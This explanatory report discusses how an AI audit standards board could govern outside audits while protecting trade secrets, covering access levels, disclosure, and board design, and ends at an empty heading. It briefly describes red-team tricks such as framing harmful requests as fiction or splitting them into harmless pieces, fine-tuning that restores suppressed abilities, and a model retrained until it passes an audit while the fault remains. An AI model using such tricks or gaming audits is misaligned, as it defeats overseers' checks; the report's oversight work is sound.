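# How a Standards Board Could Set Rules for Outside AI Audits While Protecting Trade Secrets

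## What is an outside AI audit, and what would a standards board do?

In an outside audit of an AI company, also called an external or third-party audit, people who do not work for the company examine it, or one of its systems, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence from tests, documents and interviews, then reports how well the company (the auditee) lives up to its own claims, an industry standard or the law. Much of that evidence is secret, because AI companies treat the inner workings of their models, their training methods and parts of their security as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because few people know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

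An audit standards board is a standing body that writes the rules for audits and revises them as practice changes. The United States has had one for the audits of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. For AI, such a board is still at the planning stage. Researchers have proposed designs, and three US states passed laws in 2026 that address some of what a board would do. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best current systems.

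### Internal and outside audits

Some companies have an internal audit team, whose members are employees but work separately from the product teams they check. Brundage and colleagues accept that such teams have some independence in their daily work, but judge that they fall short of giving outsiders credible assurance. The company decides how far an internal audit goes and what happens afterwards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise argues that enforcement depends on the goodwill of the organisation conducting the audit. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, agree that internal audits have advantages over outside ones, but argue that any audit needs independent reporting standards and a reporting line outside the company.

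An outside auditor works for an organization other than the company being audited, but may well spend months in that company's offices. Manheim and colleagues think it reasonable for outside evaluators to work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, with free access to the engineers and scientists who build the systems.

The vocabulary in this field is loose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for work by outsiders to assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. It lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise as advantages over purely internal review, but adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

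"Audit" should have a stricter meaning. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions from aerospace: the auditor is independent and external, the process follows a standard that others can trace, and the evidence comes from the same level as the fault, so a claim about a whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. They screened 4,259 documents, mostly on AI auditing, and kept the 58 that looked at how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds of those 58 proposed or sketched an approach rather than applying an existing one, and the reviewers found large gaps between the collection and what people expect of an audit in older fields.

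### Benchmarks, red-teaming and access

Suppose a company states that its chatbot will not help anyone write software for a cyberattack. There are several ways to check.

A benchmark test is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here the tasks might be five hundred requests for attack software, and the score would be the share that the chatbot refused. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, but they cover only the tasks in the set and the version tested. If the company later loosens a filter or connects the chatbot to a new tool, the old score no longer applies to what customers use. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift.

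Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A red team might present a harmful request as part of a novel, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. If the team succeeds, it has shown that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the result depends on the team's skill and how long it had.

An auditor can use a benchmark and a red team, but would also check that the tested version is the one on sale, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of the decision to release the chatbot, and interview the people who made it. The audit ends with a conclusion about the company's claim and a statement of how much confidence that conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge the company against outside standards, because a company can make claims so trivial that confirming them is worth little.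 Their example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

Manheim and colleagues count red-teaming as a form of auditing, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as one method within an audit. The narrower usage is clearer, because a red team has to report what it broke, but an auditor also has to report what nobody tested.

How thorough an outside audit can be depends on the auditor's access. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets an auditor examine or run the model's internal parameters and computations. Arrangements in between are often called gray-box access, for instance when the auditor can also read the model's intermediate reasoning. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice at the end of 2025, found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access. An auditor needs access to the company as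 well as the model, because someone could study every parameter of a chatbot and never see the minutes of the meeting that approved its release.

### AI standards, audit standards and regulation

An AI standard is a rule or guideline on what an AI system or its developer should do. For the chatbot, one might be that developers test whether it would help with cyberattacks before they release it. An audit standard is a rule or guideline on how an auditor should carry out and report an audit. One might be that the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests on the version that customers use and lists any records that the developer withheld. Regulation makes either kind of standard legally binding. A legislature could order developers to run the tests without ever requiring an audit. It could also require an audit but let the developer choose its own safety policy, and the auditor would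 then have to judge the developer against that policy.

Both kinds of standard already exist in voluntary form. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST released in 2023, is an AI standard. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a baseline for agreements between developers and evaluators, is closer to an audit standard. For example, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

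A voluntary standard can gain legal force without being rewritten. FPF's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how US state legislatures increasingly point developers towards frameworks such as NIST's or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These frameworks then affect whether a court finds negligence, how large punitive damages are, and what defences a company has when a regulator takes action against it.

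An audit does not enforce a standard. Manheim and colleagues compare it with a financial audit that finds a firm's debts to be larger than its assets. The firm may be insolvent, but it has not failed the audit, which has done its work by establishing the fact. They apply the same reasoning to the dispute over training AI on copyrighted material. An auditor can find out whether the material was in the training data and what the company did to keep it out. Whether the company may use it is a question for lawmakers and the public. (They also insist that an audit must be able to produce bad news, and that auditors should report a safety failure even when the company repaired it before release.)

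### The jobs a board might have

Writing audit standards is the job that gives the board its name. The standards would cover what auditors must check, what they may ask to see, how they must protect it and what they must be free to report. Beyond that, a board might:

- accredit auditors, which means formally recognising that a person or firm is competent and independent;
- inspect auditors' work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access;
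- discipline auditors who break the rules, with fines or the loss of accreditation;
- settle disputes between auditor and auditee, either over what the auditor may see or over redaction, the removal of confidential passages from a report before others see it.

Some proposals give a board other work, such as running tests or publishing audit results in one place. Proposals differ widely on how much of this work a board should do.

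| Job | Manheim and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Company-run plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write audit standards | Yes | Yes, with final government approval | Yes |
| Accredit auditors | Open question | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect auditors' work | No proposal | Yes | No detail yet |
| Discipline auditors | No proposal | Yes | No detail yet |
| Settle disputes over access or redaction | No proposal | Yes, as one possible arbiter | No detail yet |
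| Run tests itself | Open question | No proposal | Under discussion |
| Publish audit results | Open question | Possibly, on a public tracker | No detail yet |

Manheim and colleagues deliberately leave much about the board's functions open. They want companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide those functions together, because they think academic papers should not dictate them. Brundage and colleagues are more specific, and call for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to hold audit firms to account.

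The company-run plan comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and have modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Stan (2026), drawing on The Information's story and later coverage, reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set rules for pre-release tests, safety-incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers. On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the working group had not yet decided whether the body should test models itself. A US government centre already does some of that testing, but some members of the group doubted that the centre had the resources to do all of it.

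### Where a board's authority would come from

A standards board cannot by itself force a company to give auditors access. If the board publishes a rule that auditors must see the records of every release decision, a company can decline to follow it. A rule on access binds a company only if the company has agreed to it by contract, has accepted it as a condition of membership, or is required by statute to follow it.

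Evaluators and developers usually set audit terms by contract today, negotiating case by case and mostly in confidence. An evaluator who needs the developer's cooperation has little leverage to get better terms. A board could help by writing standard terms, which would bind only those who sign them but would spare each auditor from arguing for every clause. Customers could then insist on those terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits by suitably accredited auditors before they buy AI for fields such as health and defence.

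Membership works similarly for a whole group of companies at once, and is the route the three developers have in mind. The comparison with FINRA is imperfect, though, because US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. According to Stan, the developers first wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without a law behind it, the new body could bind only the companies that choose to join, and a member that disliked a rule could leave. According to 李, the membership terms were still unsettled in September, and the organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models.

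A statute can bind companies that would rather not take part. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the 2026 laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year. California's AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer or conduct an AI audit without registering with the state. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for outside assessors, known in the law as independent verification organizations. A legislature can therefore require audits and leave the detailed rules to another body.

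These routes can also follow one another. Manheim and colleagues note that parties often write private standards into their contracts, compliance then becomes normal, and regulators often adopt the standards later.

An auditor who is refused access has some recourse even where no rule binds the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company in their report. Established audit practice in other fields already allows this.

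### Disclosure to an auditor and disclosure to the public

People use the word "disclosure" for two acts. A company can disclose something to an auditor, which means letting particular people see it under a duty of confidentiality, or disclose it to the public, which means letting anyone read it, including competitors.

Financial auditing shows how much an auditor can see without publishing it. The auditor of a listed company can read all its books, including what each customer pays, each supplier charges and each manager earns. The auditor then publishes an opinion, usually a few pages long, on whether the company's financial statements give a fair picture. A rival who reads the opinion learns whether to believe the statements, but not the price in any particular contract.

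An AI audit could work the same way. An auditor might report that it had repeated the company's internal tests with the same results, and that staff had followed the release procedure, without revealing any test questions or how the company trained the model. Manheim and colleagues argue for a board partly because agreed norms for outside audits would let companies undergo them without having to publish proprietary information. Brundage and colleagues propose an intermediate level of disclosure, in which the company's directors, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair.

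The separation is not perfect, since a detailed enough conclusion can reveal part of the secret behind it. The public also has to rely on someone else's reading of evidence it cannot check. In finance, that reliance has sometimes gone badly wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen signed off on the books of the energy company Enron, and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out.

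## Why have a board rather than internal audit, publication or a fixed standard?

A standards board takes more work to set up than the alternatives. A company could check its own work or publish its evidence for anyone to check, or somebody could write one good audit standard and leave auditors to apply it. The case for a board depends on showing that none of these alternatives is enough.

### What a company's own auditors can do

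Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a full procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They note that external auditors typically had only black-box access and could not see the training data or the model's earlier versions. External audits also tended to come after launch, when the system had already harmed people. Employees can look inside the system early enough for the company to drop the product.

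The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). The paper illustrates them with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and another that wants software that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors read the product team's request and ask what the system is for, whom it might hurt and which of the company's stated principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but barely examine the system itself. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be a disappointed customer, while the worst for the screening software is a child's death or the break-up of a family.

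In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built which part and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing in advance the ways a design could fail. The photo booth no longer looks trivial at this point, because the camera may never fire for some people with autism or for customers whose culture treats smiling differently. The screening software can raise false alarms, which overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered, or it can miss cases and leave children in danger.

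In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should have produced and tick them off on a checklist. These documents include a model card, which describes how a model performs and for whom, and a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes write it themselves or make the team write it.

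Next the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious items on their list, and rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is. In the reflection stage they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and go ahead. It might well shelve or cancel the screening software. A file of all the documents lets someone reconstruct the main decisions later, and outside auditors could also use parts of it.

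Both clients are invented, so the paper shows how such an audit would run but doesn't test whether it catches faults. It also leaves open how close to equal the detector's performance must be across groups. Safety engineers usually define a level of risk that they will tolerate. Raji, Smart and colleagues think AI ethics could develop similar thresholds, but until it does, each company chooses its own.

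### Internal audit at a frontier developer

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" in the narrower corporate governance sense of a permanent team that reports to the company's directors and is independent of its executives. Under a common scheme called the Three Lines Model, the first line makes the product and manages its risks, the second gives specialist support and challenges the first, and internal audit is the third. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells them about the size of the risks.

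Schuett sees many uses for an internal audit team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed in their safety frameworks to pause if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. Pausing is so expensive that the people involved have strong reasons to find the measures adequate. Internal auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was following its framework or only appearing to. They could also challenge the interpretation of test results, since the people who build a model often run the tests on it.

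The internal audit team could also hear from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may fear being fired for speaking up, and may also have information that would cause harm if it spread. Internal auditors are independent of the engineer's managers but still part of the company, so confidentiality is less of an obstacle than with an outsider.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows decisions down and that few people know both AI and auditing. He also notes that executives often find informal ways to influence a team that is independent on paper. For that reason, he calls outside auditors an important complement and argues that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework". When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, based on public information.

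Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare an in-house team, a fully outsourced one, and a mixture in which an employee runs the function and brings in outside specialists. They rate the risk to information security as low for the in-house team, medium for the mixture and high for outsourcing. They favour the mixture, partly because employees can keep the most sensitive material to themselves while the specialists work from checklists or written answers.

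Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR, an independent research organisation that tests advanced AI, which reviewed Anthropic's own analysis of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They report that METR relied mainly on responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to rely on what it was told about those points.

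European rules allow for both internal and outside auditors. Under the EU's voluntary code, providers of general-purpose AI should allocate responsibility for systemic risk at several levels. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists internal auditors at one level and third-party auditors at another, each only "if available".

What insiders cannot supply is a reason for anyone else to believe them. A careful internal audit and a careless one look much the same from outside, and the company can keep quiet about either. Manheim and colleagues say that a business would be "farcical" if it turned away external auditors because it had checked its own accounts. They want internal and external audits together, ideally. (Their 2024 draft was harsher, and set itself against the call for internal audit by Raji, Smart and colleagues.)

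### Why publishing the evidence does not replace an audit

Outsiders cannot see an internal audit. Publishing everything would fix that, but some of the evidence would lose its value or do damage if it were public. Competitors could copy a training method, and a thief could use a description of the weak points in a company's security.

Tests also become less reliable when they are public. If the questions get into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI had secret access to the questions and many of the answers. Even without training on the questions, a developer with such access could favour whichever version of a model happened to do well on them.

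Even harmless documents need someone who can interpret them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes social scientists' attempts to get research data from Facebook. The data came late and incomplete, and the researchers could not make sense of it without a clear guide to what each field meant. Investors had a related problem with companies' reports on climate change, which they could not compare. Despite guidance from the US securities regulator, some companies disclosed nothing, others used stock phrases, and a few gave detailed emissions figures.

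Publication sometimes changes behaviour. One study reviewed by Raji, Xu and colleagues found that food businesses followed safety rules better once inspection results had to be public, although other studies found no such effect. Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend a register of audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved readers, modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles high-risk medical devices. The FDA reviews the confidential application, then releases a summary of the safety evidence and some of the data, with the sensitive parts removed. The summary is useful to the public because competent reviewers have already read the parts that are withheld.

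### The case for outsiders, and for a body to watch them

*Outsider Oversight* gives several reasons why that reader should come from outside the company. Internal auditors mostly check for problems that worry regulators and customers. For policing software, the customer is a police force, and the people the police use it on may have different worries. A company can also suppress what its own staff find. The paper mentions Google researchers who lost their jobs and could not publish criticism of large language models, and Facebook researchers whose warnings about bias and misinformation the company reportedly suppressed.

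Outsiders have also found things that official testers missed. NIST ran regular tests of face-recognition software for years without measuring how results differed between demographic groups. An outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the gap. The software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what the auditor may examine. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from a consultancy that reviewed the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently test the data or the models. HireVue also controlled what the public heard about the result.

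One paper compared thirteen audit systems, mostly American, in fields as different as nursing homes, children's toys and company accounts. Every system gave auditors some access to confidential information, so the paper rejects trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access to AI systems. It adds that companies can give access without handing anything over. In NIST's face-recognition tests, companies run their models through an interface that lets NIST measure the results without taking the models. The paper also found an accreditation scheme wherever a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor.

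They therefore propose an audit oversight board, with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US board for audits of listed companies, as their main precedent. The AI version could sit inside a public agency or stand alone as a public-interest institution. It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could also make auditors rotate between clients, forbid them to sell other services to companies they audit, and discipline those who broke the rules. It might also vet auditors before they got access to a company's systems.

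Discipline may be the most useful of these powers to a company with secrets to protect. The paper suggests that an auditor who sold a client's information to a competitor could lose the right to practise. It also proposes letting public-interest groups, law firms and journalists qualify as auditors, on the grounds that academics alone would leave many questions unasked. A developer might reasonably worry more about admitting a journalist than about admitting an accounting firm, so vetting matters more when the pool of auditors is wide.

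Some of these powers have weaker support than others. The evidence on rotation is mixed, since a new auditor takes a fresh look but has to learn the business from scratch. Studies of occupational licensing often find no improvement in quality, which is one reason the authors prefer accreditation through a professional body. They also acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete and was selected from many fields.

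Farley and Lansang's (2025) case for outside auditors does not depend on an independent board either. They also draw on financial auditing, and they call for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. A regulator could run that system by itself. Justifying a board also requires showing that the rules need constant attention that a regulator or an ordinary standards committee would struggle to give.

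### Why a fixed standard goes out of date

AI auditors already have a fixed standard, ISO/IEC 42006. BSI, the UK's national standards body, published it in July 2025 to protect customers and investors from a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). According to Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard* (2025), it sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify how companies manage AI. It does not assess AI systems themselves.

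Manheim and colleagues doubt that any fixed standard could keep up, first because the product being audited keeps changing. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a better underlying model, then the ability to read images, then the ability to make them. A standard that suited the product at its release in 2022 would have been badly inadequate by the end of 2023.

New abilities can also appear where no one planned to look for them. For example, image generators used to produce gibberish when they drew a street sign. As they learned to write real words, questions about biased language that had applied only to text models began to apply to images too.

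People sometimes find new uses for a model that hasn't changed. Experts had assumed that a model that only produces text could not carry out a project with many steps. Then in early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together and set them to work on multi-step plans. According to the paper, no internal audit had foreseen or tested for this. Advances in other technology can also make a model riskier. A model that writes software may pose no biological risk today, but could do so once better tools for biological design exist.

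A fixed numerical limit can also discourage further improvement. If a rule requires a system's score for racial bias to stay below a certain figure, and reducing bias costs money, a developer has a reason to stop just under that figure even when it could do better.

These are good arguments against a fixed list of tests, but weaker ones against a standard for auditing how a company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues say that findings about a model's behaviour lose their value quickly, because people keep discovering new ways round its safeguards, while findings about who may approve a release, and who can overrule them, last much longer. The same is probably true of the rules behind the findings. A list of attacks to try may be useless within months, while a rule that auditors must check whether the directors saw the test results could last for years.

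Manheim and colleagues partly allow for this by preferring principles to detailed rules. One principle might be that developers are open about how they trained a model. Under it, the board would set minimum requirements and adjust them as methods change. They cite accounting research in which principles led to better auditing. *Outsider Oversight* reports evidence on both sides. In Belgium, a change to more rule-based procedures reduced auditors' errors and made them more independent, but other research suggests that very detailed standards turn auditing into box-ticking. An AI board would have to work out how detailed its rules should be largely by trial and error.

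### Auditing the process and the safety culture

The board that Manheim and colleagues want would also widen what an audit covers. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe. An attacker can tamper with training data in a way that leaves no visible trace in the final model, so an auditor who tests only that model may miss the tampering.

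An audit of the process would begin with how the company is managed and how it collects data, and would continue after the model's release. Before training, developers would write down what they expected the model to be able to do, so that an auditor could later check whether it did more. Auditors might also test unfinished versions during training, because abilities can appear suddenly. They may need to test a version without safeguards, since users who are allowed to train a model further can sometimes remove the safeguards.

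The paper describes a risk of this closeness. If a company's own teams keep retraining a model until it passes a simple audit, the model may learn to pass while the fault remains. The paper therefore recommends that auditors follow development closely but take no part in it.

Their other addition is safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that determine whether people report problems and whether anyone acts on them. The US aviation regulator already assesses this, partly through employees' views of how seriously their organisation takes safety. At an AI developer, auditors could survey staff about the risks they see. They could also check that the company keeps a register of known risks, does not penalise employees for reporting failures, and has a clear procedure for stopping a training run.

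A company's paperwork can make its risk management look better than it is. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but it left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired until someone exploited them. An auditor who found a risk register at an AI company would still need to pick a few entries and check what the company had done about them.

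Part of the argument for a board is about company culture. The authors expect a company that sees its auditors as opponents to do the minimum or deceive them. They think developers will take the rules more seriously if they have helped write them. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power makes this plausible, but an AI developer may not lose customers after a failure as directly as an airline does after a crash.

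Manheim and colleagues want auditors, regulators and the public to help developers write the rules. The public here includes people whom AI systems have harmed, who rarely have a voice in current standards work. They want this involvement to continue after the first rules are out, because the effects of AI on society keep changing. They also want specialist rules for particular uses. For example, software that designs dental implants should meet a higher standard than software that designs car parts, which needs more oversight than software that makes content for online games.

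### What a board would add to a confidential audit

Manheim and colleagues spend only one sentence on their claim that a board would allow outside audits without making proprietary information public, and they support it by comparison with finance. They later propose strict measures to protect developers' intellectual property, including confidentiality agreements for auditors, and say these agreements should be public.

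A developer and an auditor can protect trade secrets without a board by signing a confidentiality agreement, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage analysis shows that an outsider can assess a company without the company publishing everything. But a private agreement cannot assure third parties that the auditor saw enough, because they cannot inspect the evidence and may not know what the auditor asked for or was refused.

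If a common standard required every auditor to examine the same categories of evidence and say what was missing, readers could judge an audit without seeing the secrets. The paper comes close to this point in discussing bargaining. Unlike auditors, regulators and members of the public do not depend on the developer for work, so they could press for more openness in a standards forum. This seems a better argument for a board than the comparison with finance, because it identifies something that a private contract leaves out.

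### Would a board be faster than a regulator or a committee?

The risk of outdated standards is a reason to have a board only if the board would update its rules sooner than other bodies do. Manheim and colleagues give examples of organisations that keep their rules current. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) routinely issues guidance when new accounting questions arise, and the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, writes letters explaining how its requirements apply to new cases.

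Neither example is conclusive. OSHA is a government regulator, so its letters show that a regulator can clarify rules without waiting for new legislation. FASB is independent, but it sets rules for how companies prepare their accounts, while other bodies write the rules for auditors. It therefore corresponds to a body that writes standards for AI rather than for AI auditors. In a less encouraging example from the paper, NIST updates its cryptography standards regularly, but regulation and standards have not kept pace with digital securities. The paper gives no figures for how long any of these bodies takes to change a rule.

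The EU's code gives some idea of what an official process involves. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, the independent experts who chaired the drafting say that it took nine months. They recommend regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Two years is a long time if, as Manheim and colleagues think, a standard written today is unlikely to be good enough in one. But the chairs favor regular reviews because they make the rules predictable for the companies that have to follow them. A board would face the same trade-off between keeping rules current and keeping them predictable, because an auditor cannot fairly judge a year's work against rules that changed every month.

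The chairs also want the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, to issue guidance continually between reviews. A board could divide its work similarly, perhaps by consulting widely before changing a principle and letting a small technical group update the tests as new attacks appear. Manheim and colleagues want wide participation but do not discuss its tension with speed. Without some such division of work, wide participation could easily slow the board down, since more groups would have to agree.

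A body's staff may matter more than its legal form. The chairs ask for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recruit much faster, and they worry that nobody there has the job of watching the frontier of AI. *Outsider Oversight* also doubts that government agencies have the capacity to inspect AI at the scale required. An independent board might more easily hire experts at market salaries, but only if it had the money. The evidence supports giving some competent body the permanent job of revising audit standards, but it does not show that this has to be a new board.

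### Would one more standard-setter make things worse?

Manheim and colleagues argue that AI already has too many standards, and that inconsistent rules divide people's efforts and make it harder for any one method to become the norm. In their 2024 draft, they called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful" because it adds to the number. In the published version, they direct that criticism at current approaches. The same objection could be raised against a new board, since it would add standards too.

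They think the field lacks a body that can say which proposals are obsolete and when practice has overtaken a regulation. A board with that role could retire old standards as well as write new ones, and it would work with regulators and international agencies instead of competing with them. They expect the board to create less bureaucracy than the likely alternatives would, though they concede that the attempt at coordination might fail.

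The answer depends on other organisations accepting the board's decisions. BSI will not withdraw an international standard because a new body in another country says it is out of date. The field has also become more crowded. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article, reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, has founded a nonprofit called AVERI to set standards for AI audits. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning and the working groups under California's SB 813 would add more standards. A board that only added its own standards to these would do some of the harm the paper warns about.

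Government recognition would help. Mueller and a co-author (2025), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, accept that AI standards are nonbinding and open to capture by industry, but hold that thoughtful institutional design and government support can manage both problems. For example, a government could name one body's audit standards in its laws and purchasing rules, which would give auditors a strong reason to follow those standards over others. It could choose an existing body as easily as a new one.

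### Membership, money and powers

Much therefore depends on the design of the board, which Manheim and colleagues leave mostly open. They do not say how many seats each group should have, who would appoint the members or how the board would vote. This gap is important because they criticise standards that companies control, yet want companies to have an active role. Developers with a third of the votes could advise the other members, but with a majority they could decide which of their own secrets auditors may see.

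They call the funding model critical but do not propose one. Fees from developers would make the board dependent on the companies whose audits it regulates, and a government grant would expose it to changes of government. *Outsider Oversight* suggests paying auditors from a central fund, so that no company pays its own auditor directly, but it does not work out how to fund the board.

The paper seems inconsistent about powers. It says that an audit only establishes facts, but it also says that standard-setting groups should define tests that models must pass, and "otherwise halt development or release of a model". Stopping a release is a regulator's job, and a board could not do it through contracts and voluntary membership alone.

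## What must an auditor see, and which of it is secret?

A board that sets rules on access has to start from what auditors want to find out, because different questions call for different evidence, which exposes different secrets. For example, an auditor needs different evidence to check whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests than to check whether the directors saw the test results. Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of information that a company might share with an auditor, from the model's parameters to casual conversations with employees.

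### What each kind of access shows and exposes

Black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs to test a model. As with red-teaming, one harmful answer is enough to prove a fault, but finding none proves little, because nobody can try every input and some faults appear only after an unusual trigger. The auditor also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. If the product is already on sale, an auditor's queries reveal little that a customer could not learn. But a large number of queries can reveal a lot, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

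A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. To measure that ability, auditors need a version with few or no safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. Its answers show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, but not how often they fail in the product, so auditors need the ordinary version too. Sharing the helpful-only model mainly endangers the public rather than the company's profits, because its answers may be hazardous.

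Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends letting auditors fine-tune models to look for abilities that ordinary questions miss. The result can be ambiguous, because the extra training may have taught the model the ability. A company can offer fine-tuning without handing over the model's parameters. But fine-tuning well takes code and settings that the developer may have spent months refining, and auditors who use the developer's versions will see them.

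With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model hardest towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study how the model represents ideas internally. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) explains why this matters for bias in hiring. An auditor can easily test the effect of a PhD by adding it to a CV or removing it, but gender is harder to isolate because a model may infer it from several other details. Even with this access, nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. The parameters are the most dangerous thing to lose, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

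An auditor who can see the training data can look for harmful material, copyrighted works and signs of tampering. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. But the same data can produce models that behave very differently, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone how the finished model will behave. A company may want to keep its choice of data secret, and the data may include private information about individuals.

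The training procedure, which Cen and Alur consider arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, has the same limitation. An auditor can still find a questionable decision in it. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The change spread emotional content, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who read the formula in 2017 could not have predicted these effects, but could have asked the company to justify the weight.

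Logs record which training runs took place, how much computing power they used and which version of a model answered customers. Auditors can use them to look for models the company did not mention. Logs are weak evidence of whether a model is safe, and a dishonest company could alter them unless the logging system makes tampering visible. A competitor could use them to learn the size and aims of the company's research projects.

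Minutes, release checklists and internal messages show who approved a product and what they knew. They may also contain business plans and details of unreleased products. These records may not match what people did, so auditors also interview staff. Interviews can reveal a habit of cutting corners that no document mentions, but they depend on people's honesty and memory. Engineers may also accidentally disclose know-how that the company has never written down. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk here than auditors, because developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

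The labels black, gray and white box are a poor guide to how much a company reveals. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small part of a model's parameters is unlikely to be dangerous, but some calculations that combine parameters with activations (the numbers that pass through the network) could let someone reconstruct the parameters. Researchers also apply the labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data under gray-box access, and Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning in a separate category with documents and source code. A contract that promises "gray-box access" could therefore mean several things.

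### Is black-box access enough?

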